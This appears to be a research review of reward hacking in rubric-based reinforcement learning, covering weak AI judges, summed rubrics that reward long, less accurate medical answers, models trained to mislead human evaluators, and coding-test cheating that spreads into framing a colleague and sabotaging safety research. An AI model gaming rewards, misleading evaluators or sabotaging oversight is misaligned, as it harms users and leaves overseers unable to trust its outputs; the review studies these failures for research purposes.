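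The search also made the experts' rubric less explicit. Early versions had fixed rules, such as a cap on the total score for any response with an invented citation. Later versions dropped most of these rules, left the judge to combine the criteria, and matched the reward model better. People who read such a rubric can see its criteria but not how the judge weighs them against each other.

ARGO would be most useful if developers could delete an unwanted preference from the rubric and then train a model that lacks it. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably this would work. Finding out would require training models on edited rubrics and checking whether the unwanted behaviour has gone and whether anything else has got worse.

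### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much harm a poor judge can do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models graded the same responses by the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the judge's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

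| Subject | Judge | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28% throughout |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of the criteria when it judged the untrained model's medical responses. Training reinforced the responses that drew these mistakes, so the mistakes became much more common. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge about as much as the smaller one did.

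The two judges had performed similarly beforehand on a separate set of medical responses, where the weak judge's agreement with experts was 76.3 out of 100 and the strong judge's was 80.2. The panel members also scored about 80, so the panel is an imperfect reference, although requiring all three to reject a credit makes the estimates cautious. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, gives some independent support. On it, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21 to 29 out of 100 and then slipped to 28, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 32.

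The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36 per cent, the response met only part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the response implied but didn't say, and in 29 per cent it accepted a similar topic or idea in place of the exact claim. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

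Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the rule from its application more directly. They left the rubrics unchanged but added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had one of four features: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular format. They tested each feature on two datasets, and in six of the eight cases the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. A model trained on medical questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 when trained without a bonus and 42.8 before this training.

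A reviewer who read only the rubrics could not have found the cause. The experiment doesn't show how common such biases are in real judges, because the researchers planted the ones it tested. But models tended to exploit features sooner if they were already more common in good responses than in bad ones, and a reviewer would have the least reason to suspect those features.

### Following the rubric and answering worse

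A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after training with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

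| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The share of safety disclaimers it included, by weight, rose from 26 to 60 per cent, but the panel didn't think the answers were any safer. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing all the ways an answer can mislead is much harder than listing what a good answer should contain. They present this as a plausible but unproven explanation, and they trained each model only once.

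*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set measures coverage, or how much of the expected content an answer includes. The other measures appropriateness, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear. Doctors agreed on this second set, and the researchers kept it out of training. Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text.

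The researchers then kept every criterion word for word but changed how they combined the scores. They grouped related criteria, and a response earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. If the first four criteria in the invented rubric above form one group, both replies score 4/16, or 0.25, and advice about fluids no longer makes up for a missing referral.

Grouping criteria changes how much the model gains by improving on one of them. In a simple sum, the gain depends only on that criterion's weight. In a group, the gain is the whole group's weight multiplied by the chance that the response meets all the other criteria. If there are three others and the model independently meets each half the time, the gain is one-eighth of the group's weight. If the model nearly always meets all three, the gain is close to the group's full weight.

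| How training used the medical rubrics | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

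Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. The researchers' own method, in the last row, did slightly better than grouping but still left the model's appropriateness well below its starting level. This method can cancel a group's points for a fault that no criterion mentions, such as delaying urgent care. But it still adds the groups' scores together, so the model can keep gaining points by adding material.

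The overall score, which the judge gave after reading the whole list, did almost exactly as well as the researchers' method. Summing the criteria is more readable, because people can follow the arithmetic but can't see how a judge arrives at a single score. In this experiment, though, the sum did worse than the overall score.

Of the four subjects tested, medicine fared worst, with training on summed rubrics lowering appropriateness by 28.9 points. Appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, so summing can't be the whole explanation for the drop there.

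### Making a rubric harder to exploit

Developers can also change which criteria count from one training step to the next. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics in the usual way. The score given by a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 per cent. The researchers then left out a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion wouldn't always be rewarded.

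This made the decline smaller but did not stop it. In science, where the fall was steeper, the stronger judge's score dropped 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria missing and 21.5 points with the full rubric. The stronger judge cost about twenty times as much to run, so Yang and colleagues used it only for occasional checks.

Another remedy is to give the AI judge less to do. For questions about images, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, have a language model copy the relevant value, such as a time or a number, out of a response without seeing the correct value. A program then compares the copied value with the correct one. An AI judge marks only the criteria that no program can check, and a response that fails an essential criterion gets no credit, however well it does on the rest. This use of programs reduced false credit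 from 21.2 to 18.0 per cent on responses designed to fool the judge, and from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent on responses that never gave a final answer. A model could still exploit the remaining mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to tell when to stop training without using a stronger judge. They give the model the rubric and have it write responses, then measure how much less probable the model's output of those same responses is when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model improves. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, although the judge's scores were still rising.

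### Criteria that people judge directly

A model can learn to exploit the mistakes of human judges, even though using them avoids the faults of AI judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages from QuALITY and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which outputs came from a trained model.

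Collecting verdicts during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the questions, they used reward models trained on people's judgements. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, a criterion that anyone can read and compute. They chose this criterion because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

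| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, from verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, from the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training the model raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. In the first row, people ended up judging worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

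The question-answering model learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code, so people relied more on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its code was clear enough for people to find the mistake.

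The programming result is the stronger evidence against readable criteria. Everyone could understand the two-test rule, and it matched people's verdicts better than the full set of tests did. It failed because it also missed what people overlook. When Wen and colleagues trained on correct answers instead, the models improved and misled people much less.

These models were small by current standards, and the people worked under time pressure with no one, such as a debate opponent, to point out faults. A reviewer with a day would surely catch more, but developers need so many judgements that each gets little time. Checking a few examples by hand may not reveal the problem either, because the developer can be misled in the same way.

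### Cheating on coding tests

A model can still cheat when a program runs the tests and no judge is involved. It can recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers, or end the program with a success signal before any test has run. A programmer who reads the code will spot either trick, and developers can block it once they know about it, but by then the model may have learned something worse.

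In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that those models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research.

Attempts to reproduce the finding have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of Britain's AI Security Institute, used openly available models. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their misbehaviour elsewhere varied widely. In one test, a model works as a trading assistant and finds out that its role will grow if the firm catches a human colleague breaking the rules. One small model that had learned to cheat framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials, though its average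 rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8 per cent. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned in training to use tricks that the researchers had described in its prompt, but its behaviour elsewhere hardly changed.

Jose and Stastny, working with Redwood Research, got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions would fail, and described the tricks in the prompt. Misbehaviour elsewhere increased only in runs where the model learned to cheat. When they also stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but elsewhere it behaved much like a model that had never learned to cheat.

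They then tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model's answers supported this view, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not seen the documents. Its overall misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. An overseer who trusted the model's answers would have expected it to misbehave less than the others.

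A flaw in a readable test can therefore cause harm far outside the test, and developers have to look for that harm in the trained model because reading the test won't reveal it. In September 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks hadn't warned of misalignment that severe. It has since added a check that gives the model a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, similar to Jose and Stastny's problems.

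### Diagnosis, dispute and repair

None of these experiments compared the damage from training the same model on a readable rubric and on an opaque reward model. They show that readability doesn't prevent reward hacking, but they leave open whether it makes a difference. It could still help people find out what went wrong, object to it and fix it.

Readability clearly helps with diagnosis. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace each wrong credit to a particular criterion and read the judge's reason for giving it, whereas a reward model gives only a number. But they discovered the problem by bringing in stronger judges, not by reading the rubrics, because the training score kept rising. Some kinds of diagnosis also don't need a readable criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its rubrics before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing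 it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Developers could run the same test on a reward model, but a rubric also lets them see that a needless medical test doesn't lower the score because no criterion forbids it.

Readable criteria help more with disputes. A doctor who sees that 90 per cent of the weight goes to what a response includes can object, and propose a new criterion, without access to the model. A patient harmed by a chatbot could point to the missing criterion in a complaint. With a reward model, outsiders can only collect bad outputs and argue that something must be wrong with the score.

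The amount of text limits this benefit. If all 12,519 medical training prompts have about 26 criteria each, there are about 325,000 criteria in total. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 900 hours, or half a working year. An automated process wrote these rubrics, so people who read only a sample would be trusting AI for the rest.

A readable criterion is easier to try to repair, and sometimes the repair is simple. Developers can block a known trick in a coding environment, and Jose and Stastny used a patched version of theirs to train models that didn't cheat. Subtracting one bias from a reward model can strengthen another, as the length-penalty experiment showed. But people can be wrong about which edit to a rubric will help. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing the weights to stop minor advice from outweighing a missing referral left appropriateness at 25.3, no better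 than before. The researchers could tell that this repair had failed only because they had kept the doctors' criteria out of training.
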